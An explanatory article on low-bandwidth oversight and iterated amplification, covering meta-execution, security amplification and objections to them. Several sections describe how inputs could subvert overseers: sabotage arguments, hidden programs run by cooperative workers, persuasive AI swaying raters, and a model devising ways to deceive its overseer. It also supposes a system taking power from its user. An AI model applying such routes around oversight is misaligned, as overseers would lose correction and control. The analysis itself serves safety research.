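# Low-bandwidth oversight of AI systems and the recovery of lost performance

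## What a low-bandwidth overseer is

Low-bandwidth oversight is a proposal for training AI systems under an overseer who sees only very small pieces of any task. The overseer is the person or system whose judgements supply the labels, scores or demonstrations from which a model learns. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI during the main debate about the idea in 2018, made the proposal. Its purpose is security, because a very small input leaves little room for anything that could mislead or manipulate the overseer. But the overseer also loses abilities that a person has when looking at the whole task, and much of the debate concerns how far other methods can recover them.

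Some tasks need unusual kinds of oversight because people cannot grade them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Neither approach works for designing a city's transit system, because one person can't produce a good design or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's. Developers could in principle wait to see how the system turns out, but in the paper's example each new data point takes ten years to arrive. In practice they fall back on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

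Better models have not made the problem go away. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists Christiano's method among the main techniques for keeping very capable systems under control. In its numerical examples, oversight arranged in several levels succeeds less than 52% of the time once the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline overseer, and the rate falls further as the gap widens. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player takes about ten points for every one the weaker takes.)

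### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Christiano proposed that the overseer become more capable along with the system it oversees. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to AI assistants. Distillation then trains a faster model to imitate the amplified overseer. The two steps alternate, and one of the toy tasks in the 2018 paper shows how they fit together.

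In one example, 64 numbered lockers each hold a slip with a locker number on it, and every number appears on exactly one slip. A typical question is where you end up if you start at locker 3 and follow the slips four times. The overseer, H, may ask only two things per question. The assistant, X, is a model that at first gives random answers.

In the first round, H answers only two-step questions. For example, H opens locker 3 and finds the number 41, then opens locker 41 and finds 17, so the answer is 17. H works through many such questions without help from X, and X trains on the results until it can answer any two-step question immediately.

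In the second round, the question is where four steps from locker 3 lead. H asks X where two steps from locker 3 lead, and X answers 17. H then asks where two steps from locker 17 lead, and X answers 20. H reports 20. Together, H and X have answered a question that neither could answer alone. X now trains on four-step answers, and a third round would reach eight steps. However many rounds there are, H asks only two questions to produce each answer.

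Mathematically, the slips are a permutation σ, and H contributes only the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra look-up for odd numbers of steps. Christiano and colleagues replaced H with a hand-written program and trained X on five tasks of this sort. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The permutation task took about 7,000 calls to H, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but not that people can split up real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues say. A program did all the splitting, and the tasks came with a known way to split them.

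Distillation usually loses some ability, because the fast model is an imperfect copy. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a guide that includes Christiano's comments on a draft, explains that if amplification raises ability by a and distillation lowers it by d, a round is worth running only when a is larger than d.

In a version without the model, H can consult only people exactly like H, who can consult further copies in turn. For 32 steps, H would ask two copies about sixteen steps each, those two would ask four copies about eight steps each, and so on down to people who open lockers, for a total of 31 people. Christiano calls the idealised version of this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can run it for a hard task, because the number of people grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. But HCH gives a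 fairly precise meaning to "what this person would conclude with unlimited help", and amplification and distillation are a way to approximate it.

The hope for HCH is that some people are capable enough for a sufficiently large tree of their copies to solve any task that matters, and that the tree would stay corrigible. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible system tries to help its user and keeps the user informed and in control, which differs from pursuing the user's good. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* quotes his example of a system that effectively optimises an indirect definition of his long-term values. Such a system would probably take power away from him in the short term to expand faster, which makes it "aligned" but not "corrigible". Corrigibility looks like the easier target of the two, since a system needs only a basic understanding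 of people to work out that they would object if it lied to them or killed them. The concept still has no formal definition.

A group of corrigible members is not necessarily corrigible either. Christiano gives an example in *universality and security amplification*, the essay that sets out the low-bandwidth proposal. Suppose a group of helpful workers first asks what the user wants, gets a representation of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is harmless by itself, but together they produce a system that optimises for a possibly wrong model of the user, though nobody in the group chose to build one. Whoever splits up the task therefore has to know which splits are dangerous, and Christiano expects that knowledge to require theoretical progress as well as good sense.

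### The two overseers

This leaves open how much H may look at. William Saunders pointed out in 2018 that Christiano's writings support two quite different pictures of the overseer, and that arguments for one often do not apply to the other.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to spend on a question. They may read as much of the material as time allows, including the results of delegated subtasks. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful. It is an open question whether tasks can be broken into pieces of that size. For example, it is unclear whether people who have never studied a subject could solve a problem from its textbook if each of them had 15 minutes with the book.

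A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a small finite set. This restriction applies to both the original question and the answers to the overseer's own subquestions, so the overseer cannot get around it by asking for a long report. It can still pass material along unread, for example by giving another copy of itself a pointer to a document and asking a small question about the contents. Christiano calls this approach meta-execution, in which many workers each handle a small part of the input or the reasoning and none of them sees the whole.

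The 2020 guide illustrates the arrangement with a system that has access to the internet and is asked why the Roman Empire was so successful. The top worker sees the question and knows that the internet exists, but does not read it. That worker passes narrower questions to the workers below, who do the same, and only those at the bottom look up single facts. The workers then pass their answers back up, and each level combines a few short answers into another short answer.

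### The sizes in pixels, letters and words

How small the inputs have to be depends on how large the set of possible inputs can get before it contains an attack. An attack is an input that makes an otherwise cooperative overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Christiano offered guesses about this threshold in *universality and security amplification*, writing that he felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and that he did not know where in between attacks would appear.

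Saunders interpreted the two numbers as sizes of the set of permitted inputs. Picking one item out of 10⁸ takes log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits, and picking one out of 10³⁰ takes about 99.7 bits. The table gives the largest whole number of units that fit in that many bits.

| Unit | Bits per unit | Fits in 10⁸ inputs | Fits in 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 4 | 6 | 24 |
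| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 21 |
| Arbitrary words from a list of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| English words, weighted by frequency | 11.8 | 2 | 8 |

The first three rows agree with Saunders's own conversions, except that he rounded 21 letters down to 20. The last row differs from his. He put the range at 10 to 38 words of typical English text, which works out at about 2.6 bits a word. That is far too low, because 2.6 bits is the figure for a letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon assumed that the nth most common English word has a probability of 0.1/n and calculated 11.82 bits a word. He then divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits a letter. At that rate, 26.6 bits correspond to 10 letters and 99.7 bits to 38, so Saunders's 10 and 38 are counts of letters. The corresponding numbers of words are about 2 and 8.

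Shannon's sum also needs correcting, though by less. If the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n, the probabilities add up to one at about rank 12,370, not the 8,727 he gave, and the entropy is about 9.7 bits a word. That makes the range roughly 3 to 10 words.

Words in running text are easier to predict than words on their own, so they carry fewer bits, but not few enough to support the original estimate. Shannon had a person guess the next letter of a text after seeing the hundred or so letters before it, and from the guesses he estimated that each character, including spaces, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Even the lowest of these values gives only about 8 and 30 words. It also assumes that the reader already has the preceding text, which a low-bandwidth overseer does not. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language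 models as the guessers and found values within Shannon's bounds at a hundred characters of context, then a slow further decline out to about 10,000 characters. Those lower values apply only to a reader who has just read several pages of the text.

The correction makes the proposal look more severe than Saunders's summary of it. Thirty-eight words make a short paragraph, which is enough for a simple argument that a person can follow. Eight or ten words make one sentence, and two or three are barely a phrase. The correction also affects an illustration in the 2020 guide, where a filter cuts text into strings of ten words and lets them through one at a time. The guide's point is that such a filter would be too simple for anyone to corrupt, which may well be true. But a ten-word string carries about 100 bits, estimated from word frequencies, and that is the number Christiano was uneasy about.

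The word counts are averages, though, so they don't limit how long a sentence can be. Christiano's numbers are counts of draws. He imagines asking a person to come up with queries at random, and defines the complexity of a query Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that the person produces Q. A hundred million draws contain at most a hundred million different queries, so Saunders's reading is a fair approximation. But a familiar question such as "When did the Great Depression start?" could easily turn up in that many draws despite its length, while a particular string of six random letters probably would not. In the same essay, Christiano says the resulting overseer can respond only to the billion most common queries, which is about 30 bits.

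The locker puzzle happens to fit. With 64 lockers and fewer than 64 steps, H needs 6 bits for the number of steps, 6 for the starting locker and 6 for each answer from X. The total is 24 bits when the number of steps is even and 30 when it is odd. H never sees the full set of slips, which would take about 296 bits to describe.

### The overseer as a lookup table

Because the set of permitted inputs is finite, a lookup table could replace the human overseer. Someone would show the overseer every permitted input once and record the responses. At 30 seconds an entry, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 400 working years to fill, which is expensive but imaginable for a large organisation. A table with 10³⁰ entries would be impossible to fill in practice, but it would still be equivalent to the overseer.

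Shannon had used the same step for another purpose. His scheme for compressing text required an identical twin of the person who guessed the letters, so that the twin could reconstruct the passage at the other end of the line. He then showed that the twin was unnecessary. There are only finitely many sequences of N letters, so the first person could give a guess for each one in advance, and the complete list would replace the twin.

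A fixed table can replace the overseer only if the overseer carries nothing over from one question to the next. Low-bandwidth oversight requires this, since a remembered conversation is also an input. Saunders drew a test from the replacement. Anyone who doubts that a great many lookups in a fixed table could accomplish some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could, however intelligent the human who filled in the table. When a person answers questions only three words long, most of the system's intelligence has to come from the way the questions connect, which talk of "a human in charge" tends to hide.

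Christiano accepts the equivalence and calls an overseer universal if enough copies of it can reach any level of sophistication in reasoning. If an overseer restricted to simple queries is universal, then the table of its responses is a small "core" for reasoning, which researchers could in principle study and verify entry by entry. He thought that if amplification worked well at all, there was about an even chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

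### Limits of time and limits of security

Both overseers see only part of the information, but for different reasons. The high-bandwidth overseer is limited by time. At 200 words a minute, they can read 3,000 words in fifteen minutes, which is about 10,000 bits even by Shannon's lowest estimate. They may read any page, and a longer session lets them read more. The low-bandwidth overseer may have a year to think about a three-word question but is not allowed to read a fourth word. More money or patience relaxes only the high-bandwidth overseer's limit.

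The two are easy to confuse because both lead to splitting up the task. In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues let H look at small parts of a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document. The reason they give is that the material is too large for one person to observe directly, which does not involve attacks. An experiment with workers who are short of time can therefore show whether splitting works with pieces of a given size, but not whether those pieces are small enough to be safe. Pieces that take a person 15 minutes to read are hundreds of times larger than Christiano's limit.

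### What it means to recover performance

Christiano concedes that the tighter limit reduces ability. In his example of translating from French, quality falls if no worker may look at a whole sentence, and after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Universality does not solve this problem, because a group can reason as well as anyone and still lack the necessary knowledge.

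Recovering performance means regaining what the restriction took away while keeping the security it was meant to provide. Recovery can be measured against a person who sees the whole task, such as an ordinary translator with the full sentence, or against the best model that developers could train by the same techniques without the restriction. Christiano uses the second standard in his comments on the 2020 guide, where he counts the method a success if it produces models that compete with the best anyone is making. That standard is harder wherever unrestricted models already outperform people, so a method could match a person's performance and still fall short of it.

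The restriction applies to the overseer but not necessarily to the trained model. In the 2018 experiments, X read the entire set of slips while the overseer saw a few numbers. Christiano and colleagues say that X may learn to treat a problem as a whole even though the decomposition never does, so training could recover some of the lost ability. But the model learns from the overseer's judgements, and if those do not distinguish a good translation from an adequate one, training will not favour the good one.

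Saunders named two ways the system might make up the rest. It could search over a space of possible solutions, so that the overseer only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one. Or it could learn from the work of insecure humans, who see whole tasks and so could be corrupted by an attack, provided it can reason about when their data is safe to use. He added that either solution might look quite different from human reasoning.

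## The case for small inputs

Christiano accepts these losses because he thinks that some inputs may reliably turn a cooperative person into an uncooperative one, and that adding more people would not help. He therefore proposes making every input too small to contain anything that could do this.

### Random lapses and attacks

A person can fail at random. Christiano, for example, says that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to see the world burn. His remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to combine several members who usually cooperate into a group that fails less often than any one member.

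In his simplest version, three copies of a person each propose an action. All three then vote for every proposal they approve of, and a random draw settles ties. If each copy lapses independently with probability ε, at least two lapse with probability about 3ε², which is three in a trillion when ε is one in a million. It is much more likely, at about 3ε, that exactly one copy lapses. Choosing among the three proposals at random would pick the bad copy's a third of the time and leave the failure rate at ε, so the improvement depends entirely on the good copies recognising a bad proposal.

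Copies of an AI may not be able to lower their failure rate by voting. Computers can repeat a calculation and take the majority result because the calculation has one right answer, but a practical question may have many. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on which good answer to back, the failure rate stays at 1%. Voting also relies on the bad copy being no cleverer than the others, since a much cleverer one could sway the result. Large groups still need something like voting, because if a decision depends on ten copies that each fail 1% of the time, at least one of them fails in nearly 10% of decisions.

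Voting does not work against an attack, because copies who read the same input fail together. A clever argument for sabotage that works on one copy of Christiano will work on ten. If a copy fails with probability p on a particular input, a majority of three fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.01, the majority fails only about 0.03% of the time. But when p is 0.9, it fails 97% of the time, which is worse than a single copy.

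Security amplification is the corresponding problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano measures security by the difficulty of finding an input that makes the system behave badly. He wants each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty, because adding a fixed amount each round would take far too many rounds to make a difference. The starting system has to be fairly secure already, because amplification probably won't work if ordinary inputs often cause failures.

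Trained models have the same problem, because a good imitation of a person will fall for the same arguments the person does. Training can also introduce weaknesses that no human has, and security amplification does not remove them.

### How far text can move people

The restriction is worthwhile only if people are vulnerable to attack. The nearest current evidence comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

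In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, and professional canvassers in the third experiment managed 6.9. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

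One of the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues also bears on input size, because it held the AI systems to human length and speed. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the AI systems' lead over debaters who had practised against them fell from 4.1 points to zero. Their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how persuasive a group was.

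This supports the idea that less text means less influence, but only at sizes far above Christiano's limit. The restricted AI systems still moved opinions by nearly 10 points with about 350 words per conversation, which is more than a thousand bits even at Shannon's lowest estimate. The test also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an input of two or three words should persuade people very little, but that extrapolates from conversations a hundred times longer.

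Persuading someone to change their mind about a policy also differs from an attack, which would make them stop cooperating. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and, in the fourth experiment, how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. They report average shifts across thousands of online volunteers, whereas an attack on an overseer would have to work almost every time on one carefully briefed person. The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later.

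The fading is only partly reassuring for oversight, because developers would record an overseer's judgement straight away, when the effect is strongest. An honest overseer whose rating of a dangerous plan rises by 14 points still supplies a wrong label. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The experiments are therefore good evidence that text can mislead cooperative people, but they provide little evidence about whether true attacks exist or how short one could be.

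### Meta-execution on one question

Christiano's method for keeping inputs small is meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, which is text plus pointers to other messages or to workers. A worker sees the text, but each pointer appears only as a label such as [1]. The worker can open a pointer, start a new worker, send a worker a message and read the reply, or finish by sending their own reply.

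Messages never change once written, and neither do workers. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps both the original, who has no memory of the exchange, and a new copy who remembers it. The top worker starts with a budget of, say, a billion operations. Each look and each message uses one operation, and a worker who delegates a question must pass on part of their budget with it.

Suppose a user supplies a thousand-word newspaper article about a bank failure and asks whether the failure could have helped start the Great Depression. The system stores the article as a tree, splitting each text in half until only single words remain. The table shows some of the workers involved.

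| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Could the event in [1] have helped to start the Great Depression?" | Asks B and C for the two years, gets back pointers [2] and [3], and asks D to compare them |
| B | "In what year did the event in [1] happen?" and, after opening [1], "a text with first half [4] and second half [5]" | Asks other workers to look for the year in each half |
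| C | "In what year did the Great Depression start?" | Replies "the year is [3]", having put 1929 inside [3] |
| E, several levels below B | "Does the sentence with words [6] give the year of the event?" | Asks other workers what the parts of the sentence mean |
| F, below E | "Is [7] a year?" and, after opening [7], "1931" | Replies "yes" |
| D | "Is [2] later than [3]?" and, after opening both, "1931" and "1929" | Replies "yes" |

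A now answers that the bank failure came too late to be a cause. But A has read none of the article and knows neither year. D knows both years but not what happened in them, and F has seen only one word.

E has the hardest job, because E must find out what a sentence means without reading it. Christiano suggests that workers could build up the meaning the same way they build up everything else. One worker might see "the claim that [8] has the property [9]", and another might open [9] and find "is not doing [10]".

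Suppose the third paragraph of the article contains a very persuasive argument for sabotage. No worker reads that paragraph; each sees only short messages about parts of it, written by other workers who are trying to avoid writing anything harmful. An attacker who controls the article therefore has only partial control over what each worker sees.

Christiano tests this idea by imagining a person who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. But workers can vary their wording at random, so an attacker can't just write the phrase and has to engineer a situation in which workers are likely to produce it themselves. That is hard to do for any particular unusual phrase. The defence would fail for a phrase as common as "one more", but Christiano thinks a person with that weakness would be too insecure to start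 with.

Arguments that are more convincing than they should be are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to decide whether the conclusion follows. In meta-execution, a worker might see only "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and a record of how others answered similar questions. If one step was persuasive for bad reasons, another round can split that step further. There could still be an argument that convinces people both directly and when described abstractly, at every level of abstraction. Christiano concedes that such an argument would limit security no matter how many rounds were used. He finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and he isn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called an attack.

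Some judgements may be impossible to split into smaller ones. For example, a person may react immediately to a thought experiment about torture but be unable to explain why. Workers can still ask copies of that person many variants of the question and treat the reactions as evidence, without accepting any single one as the answer.

Christiano presents these as arguments that the method could work. He had spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about it, but he was still unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

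### The induction

The case for security takes the form of an induction on complexity. Suppose that every query has some complexity k. Let k⁰ be the complexity of the simplest questions, which workers answer directly because they can't usefully split them, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The scheme needs kᴬ to be greater than k⁰. If it is, the argument runs as follows:

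1. A query arrives with a complexity of kᴬ or more, so it might be an attack.
2. The workers split it, and split the pieces again, until every piece has a complexity below kᴬ.
3. No attack is that simple, so each piece is safe for the worker who receives it.
4. Every worker cooperates, so the group as a whole gives a cooperative answer.

The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Christiano then builds a group whose members are groups and repeats the argument. He hopes that the simplest attack will eventually be more complex than anything an attacker could produce.

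Step 2 requires each split to reduce complexity by at least some fixed amount. If each piece only had to be simpler than the query it came from, the reductions could keep shrinking and the pieces might never fall below kᴬ. The minimum reduction also determines the size of the tree. Going from 100 bits to 27 at one bit per level takes 73 levels. If every worker asks 16 subquestions, the bottom level contains about 10⁸⁸ questions.

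Nobody would run a tree of that size, because distillation would replace the lower levels with a trained model after each round. The security of the real system therefore also depends on how faithfully the model imitates each level, and the induction doesn't cover that.

### Why a subquestion must forget its parent

To show that pieces get simpler, Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance of drawing Q at random. With logarithms to base 2, a query with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn has a complexity of 10 bits.

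He imagines choosing the query by one of many harmless strategies, such as typing random characters or thinking of something that happened to him recently. In the most important strategy, which he uses half of the time, he draws a random query, imagines the group answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that come up.

Suppose that each query leads to N subquestions, and that the subquestion Q′ can come from any of the parent queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The chance of drawing a particular parent Qᵢ is µ(Qᵢ), and the chance of then picking Q′ from its subquestions is 1/N. Since this strategy applies half of the time,

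µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever

µ(Q) / Σµ(Qᵢ) < 1 / 2N.

The left-hand side is the probability of guessing the parent correctly from the subquestion alone. With 16 subquestions, this probability must be below 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent. Four of those bits offset the choice among 16 subquestions, and the fifth offsets using this strategy only half the time.

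For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If it could equally well have come from more than 32 such questions, it is simpler than any of them. The parent question is much easier to infer from "Did [a] happen before the Great Depression?", so that question may be no simpler than its parent.

The same formula gives 2 bits for two subquestions and 7 bits for 64. A worker who asks many subquestions has to make each one more generic, which probably makes it harder to get an answer that fits the original question. Christiano thinks the situation is better than the formula implies, because the other strategies will sometimes produce Q′ too and real queries vary enough to add more possible parents.

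The calculation covers only the questions that go down the tree, but workers also read the replies that come back up. Sixteen yes-or-no replies can carry 16 bits, which would use more than half of a 27-bit allowance before counting the question. The induction requires a limit on everything a worker sees, which this derivation does not provide.

Christiano didn't defend his definition of µ and expected a better one to replace it. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions. Mathematicians call a network with this kind of property a small-set expander.

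The present definition also makes part of the argument too easy, because it counts a question as simple if the workers often ask it, whether or not it is safe. If workers regularly passed on a dangerous question, that question would become more probable under µ, and kᴬ would fall. The definition therefore makes it easier to show that pieces get simpler, but the argument then depends more on the claim that simple queries are safe.

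### What a team could test

Christiano thinks people could check this claim directly. He imagines testing a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has heard about every known problem. At 30 seconds per query and 40 hours a week, one tester would get through 4,800 queries a week, or about 200,000 in a working year, and ten testers would get through two million.

The testers would also search for attacks deliberately, and he suspects that even slightly selective testing would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A year's work by ten people then equals between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. His figure of 10⁸ corresponds to deliberate search being 50 times as effective as random sampling. He would be surprised if such a search succeeded against a careful overseer, and if it did, he thinks developers could probably strengthen the overseer against whatever it found.

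The multiplier is a guess, and random sampling doesn't measure the risk from a deliberate attacker. If 10⁸ random queries contain no attack, we can be 95% confident that attacks make up fewer than about three in 10⁸ draws from µ. But an attacker does not draw from µ and can send one known attack every time, however rarely a harmless person would think of it. The test could also miss an attack that is inside the limit, because a query with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10⁸ draws.

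Testing every permitted input would give much stronger evidence than sampling, because an attacker would have no untested input to send. With 10⁸ permitted inputs and 200,000 queries per person each year, this would take one person about 500 years, or a hundred people five years. This is the best argument for a very low limit, because it lets people check the worst case.

Even a complete test can miss problems, because the overseer may respond differently on a bad day and some harmful responses may look reasonable to checkers. A lookup table would solve the first problem by fixing the responses in advance, but checkers would still have to recognise the harmful ones.

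### Groups that go wrong without an attack

Even if no worker ever sees an attack, the last step of the induction can fail, because cooperative workers may together do something that none of them would agree to. Christiano gives the example of workers who ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" This failure is harder to catch when inputs are small, because different workers may handle the two questions, and the one who handles the second sees only a pointer to the user's values. Someone who read the whole exchange might notice that the group had started to optimise for its own model of the user, but in meta-execution nobody reads all of it.

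The group can also run programs that none of its members understand. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Workers can imitate one by keeping the tape behind one pointer and the current position behind another. Each worker sees a symbol and the machine's current state, looks up the rule for that combination, and passes on the result. A few dozen rules are enough to run any program this way. An attacker could hide a harmful program in the input and hope that some worker asks the others to carry out "the procedure in [1]". The workers could then run the program even though all of them were cooperating and each step was tiny and harmless.

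A worker who sees only a few words may not be able to refuse instructions that come from the input, because they may not know whether they are helping to interpret a text or to execute it. Workers also can't refuse everything that might be part of executing a text, because a group that can reach any level of sophistication must be able to run complicated procedures that no single member can see as a whole. Small inputs protect the workers, but the group needs separate protection against what the workers compute.

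Christiano sees a related danger in patterns that spread through a large group. If workers reuse whatever approaches seem to succeed, the ones that spread most may be bad for the user. He thinks applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, although the tools to analyse it are missing. He is less hopeful about preventing harmless steps from adding up to harmful optimisation, because that would take theory nobody has yet.

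Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly could not provide security amplification on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. This concession is significant because meta-execution is the only part of the case that specifies how workers would split a query. The induction still describes what a secure scheme would have to achieve, but the procedure meant to carry it out needs additions that he had not supplied.

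### The impoverished overseer

After all this splitting, the overseer is the same person with far fewer abilities. Christiano calls this an "impoverished overseer" because the person may respond only to very common, simple queries. He thinks the overseer can lose particular skills but must remain universal, because otherwise a group of copies would get stuck at some level of reasoning no matter how many copies it had.

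The limit on complexity must therefore be high enough for the overseer to remain universal and low enough to exclude every attack. The argument doesn't guarantee that such a limit exists. If people become open to attack at 40 bits but need 60 bits to reason well in groups, the proposal fails. Developers would then have to choose between a secure system that can't compete and a capable one that is open to attack, and competition would push them towards the capable one.

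If people are universal at all, then some finite set of questions must be sufficient, because all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be enough, and that set is finite. But it includes long and complicated questions, so this argument does not show that a small set would be enough. Christiano says that finding a small one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence.

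The Turing machine shows that workers with tiny inputs can run any program, but it doesn't show how to find the right one. A universal overseer has to find it through ordinary answers to ordinary questions, without a designer who has already solved the problem.

Christiano's confidence comes largely from a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he proposes a way to split it. He reports that it seems very hard to get stuck. This is weak evidence, since proposing a split is much easier than using it to get an answer, and the subquestions may hide the original difficulty.

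He later gave "universal" a more demanding meaning, which compares the overseer with a particular computation, such as the model it supervises. The overseer is universal with respect to that computation if it knows at least as much as anyone could reasonably say the computation knows. More precisely, someone judging the two should trust the overseer's predictions over the computation's on every question, whatever else they learn about the beliefs of either. For example, if the model has worked out a way to deceive its overseer, the overseer must also know about it. A group that can reason at any level could still fail this test if it lacked a fact the model had learned in training.

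Christiano proposes letting the trained system learn what its overseers don't know from its environment, including from human experts, and store it in its own memory. The overseers then only need to be able to guide the system in using that knowledge. But any outside source could be used to manipulate the system, so it has to weigh what it could learn from a source against the risk of trusting it. Christiano claims that this approach may separate the security problem from the task of training the system, not that it removes the problem.

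## The case that splitting a task destroys knowledge

Christiano expects the impoverished overseer to lose skills such as translation, and counts on the system to relearn them from data. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been questioning him about his proposals since at least 2016, argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that an overseer who sees only fragments may also lose the ability to understand what people are asking for and to help them without taking over. The safety of the scheme depends on that ability.

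### What a translator can't explain

A good translator knows more about translating than they can put into words. Dai compares this knowledge to connection weights deep inside a neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that input is a sentence with its context. A translator who isn't allowed to see a whole sentence can't use most of their skill.

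The French sentence "Il a le cafard" literally means "he has the cockroach", but French speakers use it to say that someone is feeling low. A worker who sees only the last word will translate it as "cockroach". That mistake is easy to fix, because dictionaries list the idiom and another worker can ask whether the phrase is one. The choice between "he's feeling low" and "he's got the blues" is much harder to recover, because a translator makes it partly from the tone of the conversation and partly from a sense of what sounds right, and often can't explain it.

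In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano credits Dai with a "tight impossibility argument". Low-bandwidth overseers cannot use an ability that works only on whole inputs, so a group of them has to rebuild it from scratch. If the ability depends on facts about the world, as knowledge of French does, the group also has to learn those facts from the world again. Christiano accepts this, as long as the group keeps a good policy for using the data it receives.

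Dai asked what the rebuilding would look like if the overseer were an expert in both languages and the group had to translate at least as well as the best machine translator of the day. The only way he could see was for the expert to act as a "human transistor", working through the machine translator's arithmetic one small operation at a time. The expert would use none of their own knowledge, not even of what the words mean.

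Christiano replied that the workers don't need to copy the machine. They could turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then express that meaning in the target language. They would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which rule of grammar could have produced it, and whether a proposed meaning fits other sentences in a database. With more rounds of amplification, the representation would become richer and start to include connotations.

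This may work, but Christiano's group has to learn to analyse grammar and weigh meanings before it can translate. Ordinary machine learning systems had learned translation from pairs of sentences, without learning any linguistics. Dai pointed out that the analysis might be harder for a model to learn than translation itself, and Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of his method. This part of the translation objection still stands, because a group that could in principle translate perfectly well might learn to do so years after a competitor who ignored security.

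The group would also have trouble learning from its mistakes. Suppose the workers have never heard of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it, and a translation comes back marked wrong. They would have to find the faulty judgement among an enormous number of small ones, and they might all share the same blind spot. Training a neural network, by contrast, can adjust all the weights at once. Christiano would add the failure to a store of experience that the workers consult, and trust them to use it well, rather than try to repair the tree of questions. He called searching for trees that do well in practice "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning.

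### One request, whole and in pieces

Dai thinks that to break down a task, a person has to be competent, understand the request, and want to help in the right way. He expects the last two to depend on knowledge that people can't inspect in themselves.

Suppose the owner of a small firm writes on Monday, "Email the clients who complained about the delay on Friday." Last week the firm's deliveries were late on Wednesday and Friday. The request has three readings.

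| "On Friday" goes with | Who gets an email | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Email" | Everyone who complained about a delay | This coming Friday |
| "complained" | Clients who wrote in last Friday, mostly about Wednesday's delay | Now |
| "the delay" | Clients who complained about last Friday's delay, mostly over the weekend | Now |

An assistant who works in the office reads the whole sentence and picks the last interpretation, because the owner has been talking about Friday's deliveries all morning. An assistant who missed that conversation would probably ask. Either would also show the owner a draft before writing to a list of angry clients, although the request doesn't mention one.

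A group of workers could use the method Christiano outlined for Dai. They try every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask for the plausible meanings of each part, and then ask what each pair of meanings could mean together. This sentence has ten words, so it can be cut in nine places. The cut before "on Friday" gives the first reading in the table. The cut after "clients" leaves "who complained about the delay on Friday", and further cuts of that phrase give the other two readings. Workers who try all the cuts will find every reading.

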